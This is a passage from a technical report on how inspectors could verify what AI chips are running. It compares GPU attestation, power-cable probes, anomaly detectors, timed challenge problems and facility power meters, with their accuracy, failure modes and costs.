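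With signed readings and protected firmware, the operator's monitoring software could withhold readings but not change them, and an inspector would notice the gaps. But signatures can't show that the inspector has readings from every GPU the operator owns.

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs already have much of what this requires. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, each GPU has a unique identity key fused into its hardware, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA. When someone requests an attestation report, the GPU signs it with a second key, certified with the identity key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the report's "measurements" with reference values. These measurements describe the GPU's firmware and configuration, not how busy the chip is.

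NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the check can confirm, including the GPU's model and identity, its firmware and driver versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, and whether the report contains the verifier's random number. The list has no utilization, power or counter readings. NVIDIA says some other parts of its systems, such as management controllers and NVLink switches, also sign evidence about their firmware, but not about activity.

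NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service has the same gap. Its agent collects SM, tensor and memory activity, link traffic and power through DCGM, which runs on the operator's machine. The service separately checks signed evidence of each GPU's integrity, daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. A GPU can pass this check while the host reports a false figure for tensor activity. An inspector can examine the agent's public code, but that doesn't prove that a particular server runs the published version.

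No GPU on the market appears to sign its activity readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) says that even the H100 has no sealed usage log, and that someone who controls the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also says that tamper-resistant ways to read counters and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

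NVIDIA could probably add counter values to its signed reports, since the keys are already in the chips. It would be harder to secure those reports against an operator who owns the chips and can work on them for years. Monfared and colleagues cite low-cost attacks on confidential computing, and NVIDIA does not claim that its confidential mode resists advanced physical attacks.

This is one reason for interest in power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a set of designs for building compliance checks into AI hardware, lists performance counters and power as possible data sources and describes power as difficult to falsify without physically modifying the equipment.

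### A probe on one GPU's power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether an inspector could identify training without using the chip's own readings. They used a Rogowski probe, a coil that wraps around a cable and produces a voltage when the current in the cable changes. The probe doesn't interrupt the circuit or access any data. It can't measure steady current, and its range starts at 34 cycles per second, so the classifier had to rely on how the current fluctuated.

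The team made 930 five-second recordings of one H200:

| Work | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Inference, 17 language models | 170 |
| Full fine-tuning, the same models | 170 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, the same models | 170 |
| Training with several batches per optimizer step, the same models | 170 |
| 25 non-AI programs, including an idle GPU | 250 |

The classifier reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which describe how the signal's strength is divided between slow and fast fluctuations. It was right 97% of the time on unfamiliar language models, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

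The clearest sign of training was that the current became quieter during the optimizer step. Slow fluctuations also made up more of the signal during that step. Almost all of the signal in the AI recordings was below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases of training differed most below 200 cycles per second, which is why slower sampling did little harm. Accuracy was 95% at 38,000 readings a second and 92% at 76,000. Because the slower rate did better, differences of a few points are probably noise.

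This mark might be much fainter in a large training run. Every training recording in the test contained at least one complete optimizer step. But training steps in Alibaba's large jobs lasted 3.5 seconds or more, so some five-second recordings of such jobs would contain no complete optimizer step. The optimizer step also gets shorter when many GPUs share it. If 1,024 GPUs divide a model with 70 billion weights, each updates about 68 million. At 28 bytes per weight, as in the eight-GPU example earlier, that takes an H200 about 0.4 milliseconds. But GPUs in a large run also wait for one another, and those pauses could be a clearer sign of training than the optimizer step. A test on one GPU can't show which effect is larger.

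The team also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48 to 88% of the time. A rule that checked for the optimizer step raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. In the examples the team gives, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, so an operator who used them would need more time or more GPUs.

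Attaching a probe would also be harder in most large training servers. The H200 in this study is a plug-in card with its own power cable, but the GPUs in those servers are modules that draw power through a shared circuit board. With no separate cable to clamp, an inspector would need sensors built into the server.

### Learning only what is allowed

Kimpson used the same kind of probe and GPU but tested instead whether the current looked like work the operator had declared. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work (decode, prefill and idling), so it needed no examples of model training or of ways to hide it.

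The method is called an isolation forest. It repeatedly splits the recordings at random values of random features until each recording is alone. An unusual recording ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. The threshold is the score that 95% of a second set of permitted recordings fall below. A recording that scores above it counts as undeclared.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson ran the detector as a continuous monitor with the three-out-of-five alarm rule described earlier. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when training began in 47 of these episodes, so the other 141 are better evidence.

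The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and decoding for only 28 minutes. The false alarm came while the GPU was idle. With no false alarms in 28 minutes of decoding, the true rate during decoding could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each busy GPU. The test day included no prefill.

The result also depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. An incomplete reference can fail in a way that is obvious to an inspector. When the reference contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

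Other failures are silent. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to train the detector but kept it in those used to set the threshold, the detector scored the idle recordings as unusual, which pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on decode or idle, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Undeclared training in the reference recordings has a similar effect, which gives a dishonest operator a reason to tamper with them. Kimpson compares this to the verification of nuclear warheads, where inspectors check each warhead against a template and the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

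An inspector can test for silent failure by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the failed one flagged 0.17%. A monitor can pass this test and still miss hidden training that looks more like permitted work. The inspector also has to witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. In one check, a detector based on about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode from other days.

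Even a correct alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, because the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs. The method would suit a data center with a short list of permitted programs. It would work poorly in an ordinary cloud, where customers change their models, batch sizes and software all the time, and each change might need new recordings. Kimpson's AI workloads all used one language model with 168 million weights, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with a longer list.

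### Timing the GPU's answers to test problems

Monfared and colleagues use timed problems instead of the vendor's counters or physical sensors. An inspector sends the GPU a problem, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late. They built four kinds of test and tried them on a T4 and an H100.

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What delays the answer |
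|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try many inputs until the output of a memory-hungry function meets a target | Other use of the SMs or memory |
| Delay function | Square large numbers repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result | Other use of the general arithmetic units |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large random matrices | Other use of the tensor cores |
| Memory residency | Process a block of random data that should be in GPU memory | Moving the data elsewhere to make room |

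The inspector can check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B without repeating the multiplication, by picking a random list of numbers r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For the matrices in the H100 test, which have 32,768 rows and columns, five such checks take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication.

The proof-of-work test needs many repetitions because the time to find an answer depends partly on luck. If the average time is ten seconds, about 5% of answers take more than 30 seconds even on an idle GPU. Estimating the average to within about 10% takes around 100 answers. The delay function's timing is much steadier because the number of squarings is fixed.

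In all four tests, language models running on the same GPU delayed the answers, and larger models generally delayed them more. In the memory test, the H100 had to keep 60 gigabytes of random data in its memory and use it to answer challenges that arrived at random intervals of up to two minutes. When the data was in the host's memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A model with 72 billion weights forced some of the data out and visibly delayed the answer.

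Monfared and colleagues report that the memory test had almost no effect on the speed of the language models, while the other tests slowed them and used more power. But the memory test takes up three quarters of an 80-gigabyte H100, so a busy service would lose much of its capacity. With Mistral 7B's weights also loaded, about 5.5 gigabytes would remain, enough for the key-value caches of fewer than 30 requests of the length used earlier, compared with about 330 without the test.

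The experiments show that competing work can cause a measurable delay. They don't show that an inspector could identify training, because the competing programs in the reported tests ran language model inference. Monfared and colleagues also set no formal thresholds and give no rates of false alarms or missed activity. An inspector would need both, and would also need to know how much delay the declared work normally causes.

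The researchers do not present the tests as proof of correct execution. A quick, correct answer shows that some suitable hardware had spare capacity at that moment. The team's method for identifying hardware distinguishes GPU models but not individual chips, so it can't confirm which H100 answered. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note that the tests still run on hardware the operator controls.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

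An outside power meter can also check the operator's totals. If an operator reports 1,000 idle GPUs at 100 watts each and the meter shows an extra 500 kilowatts, something else is running. Estimating the number of operations from the energy used is much harder, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, none of which the meter measures.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the resulting uncertainty on A100s. Suppose an operator declares 16-bit work that uses 42% of the chip's peak rate for one second, or 131 trillion operations. At the measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), this work could take anywhere from 144 to 287 joules. The chip's overhead adds another 41 joules of uncertainty. In the worst case, 184 joules could go to other work without the total looking suspicious. At 0.51 picojoules for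 the cheapest 8-bit operation, the hidden work could reach

184 ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations

This is 1.16 times what the chip could do in one second of 16-bit work, so the meter alone rules out very little.

The worst case is pessimistic because the 0.51 figure comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. Parts of a real language model use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, and with that figure the same method gives a worst case of about 0.40 instead of 1.16. If the inspector can also rerun the declared work and narrow down the chip's overhead, the limit falls to 0.059. But this requires knowing the clock speed the operator used, and no trustworthy way to observe it from outside is ready for use. The team also took its energy readings from the GPU's own counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory, but an inspector can't rely on that counter.

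A meter for a whole facility may be better at detecting the rhythm of training than at setting an upper bound on the amount of hidden work. In simulated data-center recordings, Kimpson and colleagues tracked the roughly once-a-second cycle of computing and communicating, even as its speed drifted. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, provided the meter took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Runs using the strongest disguise they tried often escaped detection in a single five-minute observation, but a full day of observation caught at least 87% of them. These figures still need testing on a real facility.

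### Choosing what to trust

| Approach | Signal | Readings per second | Access needed | Main cost | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVML detector | Nine chip readings | 1 | Software on each server | Very little | The operator's software, driver and firmware |
| Signed counters, not yet available | Any signed chip reading | Depends on the design | Signed reports from each GPU | New firmware and possibly new chips | The chip maker and the chip's protection against tampering |
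| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | About 10 million, or 38,000 at the slowest | A probe on each GPU's power supply | Equipment and on-site security | The probe, and a classifier trained elsewhere |
| Kimpson | Supply current | About 200,000 | The same, plus supervised recordings of all permitted work | The same, plus new recordings when the work changes | The probe and the reference recordings |
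| Monfared and colleagues | Time taken to answer a test problem | One answer per test | Permission to run tests on the GPU | Computing time and power, or most of the GPU's memory | That the right GPU answered |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated facility | Total power | 2 or more | A meter on the facility's supply | One secure meter per supply | The meter, and a model of normal loads |

The physical measurements reduce the need to trust the operator's software, but inspectors would have to keep the equipment secure and handle a lot of data. At two bytes per reading, Kimpson's probe produces about 35 gigabytes a day, or 345 terabytes for 10,000 GPUs. A small computer beside each probe could discard most of this data and keep only the 25 numbers that the detector uses for each window.

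Inspectors might need to probe only a random sample of GPUs, in unannounced checks, while collecting ordinary counter readings from all of them. If 1% of the GPUs reported false readings, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A sensor that also measured steady current would let inspectors compare the reported power with the actual power. A clear mismatch would be a reason to investigate even if no classifier could tell what the GPU was running.
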